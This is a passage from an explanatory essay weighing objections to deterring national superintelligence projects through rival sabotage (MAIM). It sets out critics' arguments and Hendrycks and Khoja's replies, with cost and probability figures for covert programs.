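According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, likewise doubts that sabotage would cost a determined state enough to deter it. The objection is strong when the program is cheap compared with the prize. In the table above, a state seeking a $500 billion prize risks only $17.7 billion if sabotage is the sole penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that repeated sabotage would still slow the project and force its owner to spend more on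 defenses. If the owner persisted, other countries would also have better grounds for harsher action.

Abecassis also worries that if AI systems could improve themselves to superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals would have no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have this process taking months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs. Another criticism is that rivals might attack too soon because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM.

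In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect deterrence by sabotage to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous AI easier to build. They also warn that a state that cannot do enough damage by sabotage may see few alternatives to a larger conflict.

The threat is weaker still against a covert project, since a rival has to find the hardware before sabotaging it. If intelligence agencies had a 50 percent chance of finding the project in time, and sabotage then had an 80 percent chance of working, the chance of stopping the project would be only 40 percent. That would not deter the state in the example from pursuing either prize.
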